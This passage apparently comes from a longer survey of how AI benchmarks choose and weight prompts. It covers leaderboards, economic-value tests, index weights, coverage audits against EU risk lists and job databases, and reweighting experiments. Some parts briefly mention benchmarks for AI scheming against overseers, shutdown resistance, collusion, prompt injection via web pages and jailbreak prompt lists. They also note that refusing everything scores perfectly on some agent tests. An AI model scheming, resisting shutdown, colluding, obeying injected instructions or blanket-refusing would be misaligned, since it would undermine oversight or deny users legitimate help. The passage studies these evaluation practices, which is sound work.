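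The topic of the prompts affects which model wins. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topic clusters and had a language model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on Python game programming but only 53 percent on film recommendations. If half the visitors had asked for film recommendations, the two models would have looked much closer.

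An open website collects requests that no exam writer would think of, and new ones keep arriving. LMArena says its design is meant to reflect diverse real-world use. But visitors know they are comparing models, and someone with a private medical worry has little reason to describe it on a site that publishes conversations.

### Matching to queries from the web

*MixEval* (2024) combines the two approaches above to get both the topics of real requests and the cheap, reliable marking of exam questions. It matches queries that people wrote on the web to similar questions from many existing benchmarks that come with correct answers. To find the matches, a program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The resulting test has 4,000 questions, and a harder version has 1,000.

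Suppose someone on the web has asked how vaccines work. The closest question in the pool might be which cells produce antibodies. That question is on the same topic, but it has a single answer and doesn't reflect the curiosity or anxiety behind the original. Some requests, such as how to tell a friend that their business plan is bad, have no close match in the pool, so the pool can't represent them well.

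The final mix of questions depends on the pool of benchmarks as well as on the queries. The researchers found that larger benchmarks tended to supply more questions, but how closely a benchmark's topics matched the queries also mattered. This method favours common topics that earlier designers had already turned into questions with known answers, which may help explain why MixEval has so few tasks about values or alignment.

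### Economic value

Two recent benchmarks choose prompts by how much people earn from similar work. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, as doable on a computer. The 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

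Economic value determines which occupations enter the test, but they all count equally. Each occupation has 30 tasks, so it makes up 1/44 of the full set, or 2.3 percent, however many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the value that AI produces per unit of energy, instead weights each sector by its share of GDP and divides that weight among the sector's occupations by employment. It leaves wages out of this step because they would give highly paid occupations extra influence. Another analyst could defend including wages, and all three schemes would fairly be called weighting by economic value.

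The selection rule excludes manual work. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that need extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each prompt supplies the full context, whereas people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is. The test also excludes unpaid uses of an assistant, such as getting advice about a divorce, because they have no wage.

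*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from work that freelancers had already done. The researchers took the 64 work categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped those that didn't suit a standardised test, including work that requires physical presence, takes time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking) or is hard to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). That left 43 categories. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers who were willing and authorised to share them, and removed projects that needed human interaction or unusual file formats. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories.

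Mazeika and colleagues still consider the result highly representative of remote knowledge work, partly because the projects took people about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. But similar length doesn't show that the projects are representative in other ways, and 41 of the original categories have no projects. Confidential work is probably also scarce, since freelancers who had signed away the rights to it couldn't sell it again.

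The same results produce two scores that weight projects differently. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as the human did, so every project counts equally. "Dollars earned" adds up what clients paid for those projects. The median project cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. The most expensive project therefore counts at least 50 times as much as the median one in dollars earned, and it makes up about 7 percent of the $143,991 total.

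### Weights in an index of several benchmarks

An index that averages several benchmarks adds a second layer of weights. If a kind of prompt makes up a share u of one test, and that test has a weight v in the index, then that kind of prompt accounts for u × v of the index. For example, half of the questions in HLE-Diamond test reasoning and half test knowledge. The test has a weight of 10 percent in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so each half accounts for 5 percent of the index.

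The current version of that index, 5.0.1, has these published weights:

| Category | Test | Items | Weight in the index | Weight of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% | 0.165% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 0.008% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.050% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 132 | 15% | 0.114% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | 66 | 10% | 0.152% |
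| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 0.214% |
| Science | CritPt | 40 | 10% | 0.250% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% | 0.005% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.010% |

If all 5,156 items counted equally, the general category would make up 78 percent of the index and science about 2 percent. The published weights give each a quarter. This prevents the questions that are easiest to write from dominating, but it also makes the index sensitive to a few items, such as the CritPt problems.

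Weighting categories equally can hide large differences between a model's category scores. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Their average is about 26, the model's official total. A firm that wants help with office documents would learn more from the knowledge work score than from the total.

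A test's influence also depends on how its scores are scaled, not just on its published percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points thus becomes 5 points on the test and, at the test's official weight of 15 percent, 0.75 points in the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have made the same lead worth 1.5 points in the index at the same weight.

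Artificial Analysis also publishes alternative weights for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases them on how often each ability comes up in a field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase's weight rises from 15 to 30 percent, and business questions from AA-Omniscience get 25 percent. These indexes still draw on the company's existing tests.

### Construct underrepresentation

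In educational testing, the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term construct underrepresentation for a test that is too narrow and omits part of what it claims to measure. A construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure, such as reading ability or medical competence. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park, for example, would underrepresent driving ability. Messick contrasted this with construct-irrelevant variance, where scores partly reflect something the test was not meant to measure, as when a mathematics exam uses such difficult English that it also tests vocabulary.

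Whether a benchmark underrepresents its construct depends on what people claim its score shows. GSM8K contains no requests for personal advice, which is fine for a test of grade-school mathematics but becomes a defect when someone cites the score as evidence that a model is a good assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MMLU measures "real-world *text* understanding", which is far broader than the ability to pick the right answer out of four. Patwardhan and colleagues claimed less for GDPval. They called it an initial selection of knowledge work, so its lack of manual tasks doesn't contradict their claim.

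In the review by Bean and colleagues, 253 benchmarks were presented as measuring only part of the phenomenon they defined, and 196 as measuring all of it. Claiming to measure all of it requires much more evidence that the prompts cover the phenomenon. Repeating the test can't reveal poor coverage because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover too little of its construct. Someone has to compare the prompts with a description of what they should cover.

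### The dispute over general-purpose benchmarks

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no dataset can stand for ability in general, because any dataset is finite and reflects the particular setting in which people made it. They criticized researchers' use of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress. They preferred that researchers test specific tasks and make narrower claims about the results. Adding more prompts wouldn't answer the objection, since a representative sample would require a list of everything people might ask, and nobody has one.

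Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky reached a similar conclusion through economics in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020). They treated both a leaderboard and the people who use models as consumers who get some benefit, or utility, from a model. A slow model that uses a lot of energy can top a leaderboard and still be worth little to a user, because speed and energy use affect the user but not the ranking. The argument extends to prompts, since a single ranking can't match the utilities of users who want different things. A model's MMLU score rises when it gets better at professional law, which is worth nothing to a veterinary clinic.

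The usual reply is that a shared test can be useful without being neutral. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but maintains that it is more useful than any other metric for comparing language models. Comparison requires some common standard. Mai and Liang describe how Google compared its Gemini Ultra model's MMLU score of 90.04 percent, obtained with a special prompting method, with a GPT-4 score obtained by the ordinary method, under which Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent. When Mai and Liang ran many models themselves with simple, standardised prompts, Claude 2.1 got 73.5 percent instead of the 78.5 percent its developer had reported. They could find these discrepancies despite MMLU's odd weights because the weights were the same for every model.

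Shared tests also make it possible to follow progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its March 2023 release, while the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. A somewhat different mix of prompts would shift these dates, but probably not enough to close such a large gap. Comparisons over time become harder when an index's makers replace its tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1.1 of its index in August and has since moved to 5.0.1. After the minor August update, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

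The critics' objection is strongest against the claim that a score measures general ability. The reply works without that claim, but only if models rank in roughly the same order across different kinds of prompt. Otherwise, the shared ranking will mislead many of the people who use it. In the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues examined, the order was similar for some topics but not for others. The home maintenance ranking correlated with the overall ranking at more than 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. For data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

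## Audits of what benchmarks leave out

A coverage audit compares the prompts in a benchmark with a list of things someone wants tested. The auditor doesn't need any model's answers, so they can discover before anyone runs the benchmark that it could never reveal a certain failure.

### How a coverage audit works

The auditor first chooses a list of categories, such as the risks in a regulation or the tasks in a labour database. A person or a language model then reads each prompt and labels it with the categories it tests. Next, the auditor compares a sample of the labels with human experts' judgments to see how often the labeller is wrong. Finally, the auditor counts the prompts in each category and looks for categories with few or none.

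The 500-prompt test that put assistant A ahead of assistant B has 300 factual questions and 200 coding tasks. An auditor whose list of categories also included requests for advice that calls for disagreement would find that the test has none. If the list had only factual questions and coding tasks, the test would look complete.

Large audits use a language model to label prompts because there are too many for people to read. At one minute each, 195,000 questions would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Researchers can audit preference datasets using the same steps.

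### Six benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

The EU AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, and its accompanying Code of Practice lists traits they should evaluate when a model could cause large-scale harm. The list has 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software) and 9 propensities (things a model tends to do, such as making up facts). In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well public benchmarks cover this list.

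To choose the benchmarks, the researchers read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and noted which tests each company used. They set aside tests of technical skill, such as coding and arithmetic, and kept five that seemed able to reveal traits on the list. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the companies had reported using, to see whether a newer test would do better.

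| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions that need everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 |

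Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 of these questions by hand, including at least 30 from each benchmark. A question could have several labels. Three language models then labelled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, so the researchers used it to label all 194,955 questions.

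| Category | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 4.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 0.95% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.69% |
| Long-term planning and strategy | 851 | 0.44% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 | 0.42% |
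| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.33% |
| Control of physical systems | 277 | 0.14% |
| Use of tools and computers | 191 | 0.10% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.09% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% |
| Power-seeking and harmful resistance | 15 | 0.01% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.01% |
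| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 | 0 |
| Miscoordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0 |

(The article's tables differ slightly. Another one gives hallucination 106,680 questions.)

Because MMLU supplies 59 percent of the questions, these totals mostly describe MMLU. Prandi and colleagues also calculated each category's share within each benchmark and averaged the six shares. The averages were 61.6 percent for hallucination, 31.2 percent for unreliable performance and 17.2 percent for bias.

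The MMLU count is odd because the scored test has only about 14,000 questions. The audit apparently included a large file of practice questions that comes with the test but doesn't affect scores. If the researchers had counted only the scored MMLU questions, and the labels had fallen in the same proportions, bias would have been the largest category, with about 59 percent of all questions, followed by hallucination with about 31 percent. The empty categories would still have been empty.

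### What the counts in Bench-2-CoP hide

A category can have many questions and still be poorly tested. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, which received the label because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues object that this treats not knowing an answer the same as making one up. TruthfulQA has only 738 questions with this label, but its designers wrote them to draw out falsehoods.

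The category for images and sound has a similar problem, because its largest source, MMLU (6,649 questions), is entirely text. Many of the questions describe a diagram in words, so a model that can't see pictures could answer them. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment ask about ethical theories, which a model can explain well and still act against its user's wishes.

Some labels look wrong. The model marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. This seems likely to be a labelling error, since the exam consists of hard academic questions. Prandi and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the exam's designers were looking ahead to future risks. The model also labelled 1,852 of the exam's questions for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliable performance, as if it had given nearly all of them the same set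 of labels. The experts had checked only 30 questions from this exam.

The results also depend on which traits count toward each of the four larger risks named in the Code, and Prandi and colleagues decided this by discussion. By their count, 88.2 percent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but only 642 of those 171,846 labels are for manipulation, persuasion or deception. Nearly all the rest are for hallucination and bias. Another 844 questions, or 0.4 percent, bear on loss of control over AI. Of these, 813 are about misalignment and the other 31 cover autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking.

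Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even if many labels were wrong, but the expert sample is too small to confirm this. With 31 questions on cyberattacks among 194,955, a random sample of 597 would contain 0.1 of them on average, so the check barely tests the labels for rare categories. Even if the experts found no question on evading human oversight, the rule of three implies that the full collection could still hold nearly 1,000. That many seems very unlikely given what we know about these benchmarks, such as that MMLU consists of exam questions, but the sample doesn't rule it out.

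### What benchmarks contain beyond their names

An audit can also find unexpected material. BenchHub, the collection described in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, combines 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in 10 languages, mainly English and Korean. A small language model trained for the purpose labels each item with its subject, the skill it needs and whether it concerns a particular culture. There are six broad subjects and 64 narrower ones.

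The researchers compared these labels with the subjects that each benchmark advertises. One researcher read each benchmark's abstract and download page, and the full paper when those were unclear, and listed the subjects its designers had stated or clearly intended. A second researcher did the same and agreed on 91.7 percent of the benchmarks. They found that 65.1 percent of the English items fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. NQ-open, a set of general questions, includes some about Indian currency and Chinese spice powder, which count as culture. ToolBench tests the use of software tools, but some of its items require knowledge of old basketball team rosters.

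Label errors can't explain a figure as high as 65.1 percent. The labelling model got the subject right for 87.1 percent of a validation set, so if every item really belonged to an advertised subject, errors at that rate would put at most 12.9 percent of them outside. The judgment about what a benchmark advertises is probably a larger source of doubt. The two researchers' agreement rate counts every benchmark equally, whatever its size, so a dispute over one very large benchmark could change the 65.1 percent considerably.

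These items affect how a score should be read, because a model may lose points on ToolBench for not knowing about basketball. A test designer who needs questions about Indian culture can also collect existing ones before writing more. An auditor who went by benchmark names alone would miss them and report a gap that is already partly filled.

The labels also show how tests with similar names or purposes differ. Chatbot Arena has a much smaller share of humanities and social science questions than MMLU, and the Korean counterpart of MMLU differs even more from the original, with 76.1 percent of its questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A model that passes 60 percent of STEM questions and 80 percent of all others, in both languages, would score 72 percent on the English test if STEM made up 40 percent of it, and about 65 percent on the Korean one. A reader might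 conclude that the model is weaker in Korean, although the difference comes entirely from the choice of questions. The researchers also tested how much such differences in content change the ranking of real models.

An error rate of 12.9 percent distorts counts of rare categories much more than counts of common ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and six possible subjects, one of which is missing entirely. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong subjects, about 26 items will be assigned to the missing one, and the auditor will see a small category instead of an empty one. If the subject had ten items, the count would be about 34, and three quarters of those wouldn't belong there.

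An auditor can easily catch this mistake by reading the items in the smallest categories. The opposite mistake is harder to find. If a labeller doesn't recognise a subject, the labeller will leave that category empty even when the benchmark has prompts for it, and an auditor would have to look for them across the whole collection.

### Reviews of safety benchmarks

Of the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP, only BBQ and TruthfulQA are specialised safety tests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted whole benchmarks rather than single prompts, based on how much people already know about the risk.

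| What people know about the risk | Typical test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| They know it and understand it | A fixed list of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals | 170 |
| They expect it but don't yet understand its forms | A program that searches for new ways past the refusals | 33 |
| Research documents it, but safety tests rarely include it | A test on data unlike the data the model learned from | 5 |
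| Nobody foresaw it | An open-ended test that turns up surprising behaviour | 2 |

81 percent of the benchmarks test only for known problems with known triggers. One of the two in the last row used language models to write large numbers of test questions and found failures that nobody had predicted. The other let several AI agents interact, and they began to show herd behavior. The last row is small partly because a benchmark is much easier to put there after it has produced a surprise, and some of the other 208 might yet produce one.

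Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a list of the risks it covers and leaves out, which would leave auditors less to do. They found explicit statements about risks in only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

Only 36 of the 210 audited benchmarks distinguish minor harm from serious harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. For 79 percent of the 210, the main or only result is a pass rate, which ignores severity.

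A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests about self-harm made up about 5 in 10,000 and hateful ones about 14 in 10,000. Multiplying each frequency by the share of test requests the model didn't refuse gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 91,000 and 1 unrefused hateful request in 15,000. Unrefused hateful requests are therefore about six times as common, although the two refusal rates differ by less than three points. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, and it doesn't account for severity.

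Agents need different tests from chatbots, because an agent can delete a file or send money as well as write something harmful. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026. They list ten kinds of risk and rate coverage as high for misuse of tools, risks from several agents working together, corrupted memory, and privacy. They rate it as low for effects on the agent's wider surroundings and very low for robustness, which includes cases where an agent acts on a fact it has made up.

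The first author assigned these labels alone. Three language models then reviewed the finished table and suggested no change in 99.1 percent of its cells. Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates the reliability of the labels, because the models' input included the existing labels, which may have biased them toward agreement.

Some public benchmarks test capabilities that Bench-2-CoP found missing from the six benchmarks it examined. ColludeBench, from 2025, tests collusion between agents, and two others test whether a model schemes against its overseers or resists being shut down. Bench-2-CoP's finding of zero coverage describes the six benchmarks fairly, but Prandi and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that no standardised method exists for detecting such capabilities.

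Li and colleagues also recorded how the tests work, and their counts show that a coverage rating guarantees little. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 score only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score. In 34, the agent acts in a simplified test environment. Only six look for dangerous tendencies that come from the agent itself rather than from a malicious user, a trap hidden in a web page, other agents or pressure built into the task.

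Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether different tests give similar results. One measures whether agents obey harmful requests, two measure whether they resist malicious instructions hidden in their data, and one measures whether they break rules to meet a target. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than expected by chance. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but the result does not support using a good score on one agent risk as a substitute for testing another.

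### Maps of benchmarks onto paid work

Two audits in 2026 compared benchmarks against a list of jobs instead of risks. Both used O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Many of the larger benchmarks repeat similar tasks, so the researchers drew small batches from each until further batches added almost no new categories. GPT-5 labelled the resulting 10,288 tasks. On 90 of them, its labels and those of two human annotators agreed about 90 percent of the time.

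The benchmarks focus heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. Management makes up 1.4 percent of the labelled examples and legal work 0.3 percent, although the researchers estimate that 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since designers prefer tasks that are easy to state and check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

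A benchmark's size is a poor indicator of its breadth. WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks cover 8.7 percent of the job categories, while GDPval's 220 tasks cover 47.8 percent, the most of any of the 43 benchmarks.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, applies the same labelling approach to 29 benchmarks. A job task counts as covered if a language model has matched it to at least five prompts. The result depends greatly on how finely one divides the work.

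| Level of detail | On the list | With some coverage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job families | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| Occupations | 923 | 208 | 23% |
| Tasks | 18,797 | 924 | 5% |

All three rows describe the same prompts. An occupation counts as covered if any of its tasks is, so coverage looks better at the coarser levels. Lawyers' tasks have many prompts, for example, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any. Mercor also weighted the tasks by estimates of how long people spend on them and concluded that 90 percent of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

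An audit's result also depends on whether it counts covered categories or prompts. On Mercor's map, five of the seven legal occupations have some coverage, which makes law one of the best-covered fields. In the university audit, law accounts for 0.3 percent of the examples. The two audits used different benchmarks, but both figures could be true of the same collection, since a few dozen prompts spread across a small field can cover most of its occupations. A model's results on those prompts would barely affect an average that also included thousands of programming tasks.

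Mercor has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells evaluation and training data. According to its website, it supplies experts to AI laboratories and measures models with its APEX benchmarks, which are among the 29. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is an advertisement for contractors to write questions, answers and evaluation materials for training a leading laboratory's models. Mercor could be paid to do such work for any gap on the map. The university audit, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion, which makes the general finding easier to believe than the figure of 90 percent.

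That figure is probably too high for other reasons, most of which Mercor discloses. The 29 benchmarks are a selection, and a longer list could only add coverage. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family and excluded tests that leading models already pass, as well as tests that ask for an answer or advice instead of finished work. MMLU's questions on professional law therefore fill no cell on the map. Human experts checked the labels only on the APEX benchmarks, so the accuracy of the labels on the others is unknown.

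Even when a benchmark covers a task, it may test it with very few prompts. If a model fails a certain kind of task one fifth of the time, five independent prompts will produce no failures about 33 percent of the time.

### Failures that aren't on the list

An audit can find gaps only in the categories it lists. The 22 traits in Bench-2-CoP don't include a separate entry for flattering a user who is wrong. A benchmark could therefore cover all 22 without a single prompt in which the user states a mistaken belief, and the audit would report full coverage. Li and colleagues do mention agents that carry out harmful requests to please the user, but as one of several problems under goal misalignment, which they rate as moderately covered. Readers can't tell from that rating alone whether any test includes such a user.

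A more detailed task list helps, but long lists also have gaps. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built task lists for six occupations from interviews with 132 workers. They found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, according to Nordqvist's *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026). An audit based on O*NET can't show that a benchmark lacks tests for any of these tasks. The interviews were incomplete too, matching 75 percent of the tasks that O*NET lists for those occupations, as reported in EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026).

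Using two lists from different sources is a partial remedy, because each may include categories that the other lacks. An auditor can also collect the prompts that fit no category. In the university audit of agent benchmarks, GPT-5 found no matching job category for 8 percent of the examples, and reading those by hand might reveal categories missing from the list.

### Tests that auditors can't see or didn't include

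Designers often keep test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also hides the prompts from auditors. The university audit could examine only 9 of the 240 projects in Remote Labor Index and 220 of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, so both benchmarks may cover more than the published figures show.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that a gap in public accountability remains because the public can't check the results. That is a good answer to a company that offers its benchmark scores as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that the company never tested for a risk the benchmarks leave out.

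Other tests were public, but the researchers left them out. Their survey of company documents lists tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these were among the six benchmarks, so the count of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is little evidence of how thoroughly those two companies test for them. Bench-2-CoP counted no questions on automated AI research, but the university audit counts 82 tasks in MLE-Bench, a public test of machine learning engineering from 2024.

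A separate test like this makes up for an empty category only if someone runs it and considers the result alongside the main score. A useful audit for a decision about releasing a model would cover every test the decision-makers relied on, including private ones. Usually only the developer has a list of those tests.

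## Experiments that reweight the same test results

An audit can show that a test has few prompts of some kind, but not whether this affects which model ranks first. To find out, researchers recompute the scores from existing results using different weights. The models' answers and marks stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the weights.

### Prompts that models pass or fail together

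Ailem and colleagues made an early attempt to reweight test results, using four benchmarks. ANLI and HellaSwag test whether a model can tell what follows from a short text, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and CNN/Daily Mail tests how well a model summarizes news stories. For each benchmark, they built a table with one row per test prompt (1,005 to 1,221 rows, depending on the benchmark) and one column per model.

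The researchers first checked whether the prompts were independent pieces of evidence or tested the same thing repeatedly, as near-duplicates would. They shuffled the marks within each model's column, which keeps every model's average but breaks any link between different models' results on the same prompt. The real tables had more structure than the shuffled ones. When they grouped prompts with similar patterns of passes and failures, the groups for ANLI scored 0.52 for separation, where 1 is perfect, against 0.21 after shuffling. For CNN/Daily Mail the difference was slight (0.25 against 0.21). Some of this structure is unsurprising, because prompts that are hard for every model have similar patterns of results.

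Prompts with similar wording got similar results only for the news summaries. On ANLI, people's notes on why a model had failed predicted which prompts models would pass or fail together, but the text of the prompts didn't. For example, models got the arithmetic wrong on both a question about a tennis match and one about an ice hockey team's season. An auditor sorting by topic would group both under sport, along with many questions that need no arithmetic.

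The researchers then tried several ways of reweighting the prompts. One kept only the most typical prompt from each group. Others kept every prompt but gave more weight to those far from the typical one, or to those close to it. Some models moved by as many as five places in rankings of up to 14 models. Keeping only the typical prompts also makes the test much smaller, so chance may explain some of the movement.

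Finally, they gave every prompt a random weight and repeated this 100,000 times. A model's accuracy varied by up to 10 percent on three of the benchmarks and up to 3 percent on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings, while almost no pair of models swapped places on CNN/Daily Mail.

These random draws are weaker evidence about the mix than they appear. When 1,200 prompts each get their own random weight, the high and low weights nearly cancel within any category, so a category with 20 percent of the prompts ends up with 20 percent of the weight, give or take about 1.2 points. The scores vary about as much as they would if the tester had drawn another 1,200 prompts from the same source. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores would be roughly 10 points apart by chance alone. The even split between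 the top two models on ANLI mainly indicates that they were almost tied.

### Changing the mix of subjects

A better test of the mix moves weight between whole categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, whose labelled collection appears among the coverage audits, does this with the results of 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean questions. The researchers used these results to assemble tests of 1,000 questions, 100 tests under each of four rules. They drew questions at random under one rule, by subject category under another, and to match the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena under the other two.

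The gap between a model's accuracy under the most and least favourable rules averaged 3.39 percentage points in English, with a maximum of 4.95, and 4.95 points in Korean, with a maximum of 7.25. Such shifts don't necessarily affect the ranking, since a mix with easier questions raises every model's score. But *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared each model's ranks under two rules at a time and found a systematic difference in 53.3 percent of the English comparisons and 54.4 percent of the Korean ones. With 100 tests per rule, a statistical test can detect small differences, so these percentages show how often ranks shifted, not how far.

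The models' order changed more between single subjects. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5 percent) had one order in science and the opposite order in art and sports. The typical model ranked five places higher in its best subject than in its worst.

Models with similar overall scores often had different strengths. For each pair of models whose overall English accuracy differed by at most 5 points, the researchers averaged the size of the gap across subjects, ignoring which model was ahead. If one model is 5 points better in half the subjects and 5 points worse in the rest, its overall lead is zero but this average is 5. The median pair was 1.24 points apart overall and 4.70 points apart by subject.

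To see whether this could affect a purchase, the researchers built tests for five imagined products. For an English legal chatbot, they selected questions that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. On a general test drawn by subject category, Qwen3-Next-80B came first and Qwen3-30B second. On the legal test, those two swapped places and Qwen3-32B, previously third, dropped out of the top five. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same, but the third-placed model dropped out of the top five. The top five changed for all five products. Ranks alone don't show how much a customer would gain by switching models, and the gain could be small when the top two trade places.

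### Random and worst-case weights for whole benchmarks

Other experiments vary the weights of whole benchmarks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored 4,576 models by averaging six benchmarks with equal weight. The benchmarks are IFEval (following exact instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

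One experiment used 10,000 random sets of six weights, with all possible sets equally likely. The top model changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Repeat runs used weights that stayed closer to equal and weights that varied more.

| Typical distance of a weight from one sixth (standard deviation) | Draws in which the top model changed |
|---|---|
| 4.8 points | 12% |
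| 6.7 points | 19% |
| 14 points | 38% |
| 29 points | 63% |

The 38 percent figure therefore depends on how far from equal someone thinks reasonable weights might be. It also depends on the number of models, since a leaderboard with thousands of them is likely to have several near the top with almost the same score. The winner under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, so it would have been a poor choice for a company that wanted a mathematics tutor.

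Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for the worst case rather than the typical effect that random weights show. They imagined replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. If half the key is random, that half adds the same expected score for every model, so the gaps between models on the task shrink by half. The order of the models on that task stays the same, but the task has half as much influence on the average. They searched for the noise levels that would disturb the overall ranking most, which is equivalent to searching for the most disruptive weights, and called the resulting disturbance the benchmark's sensitivity.

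A benchmark's diversity is how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. It is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and 1 when the rankings have nothing in common. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that the worst weights reverse |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
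| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
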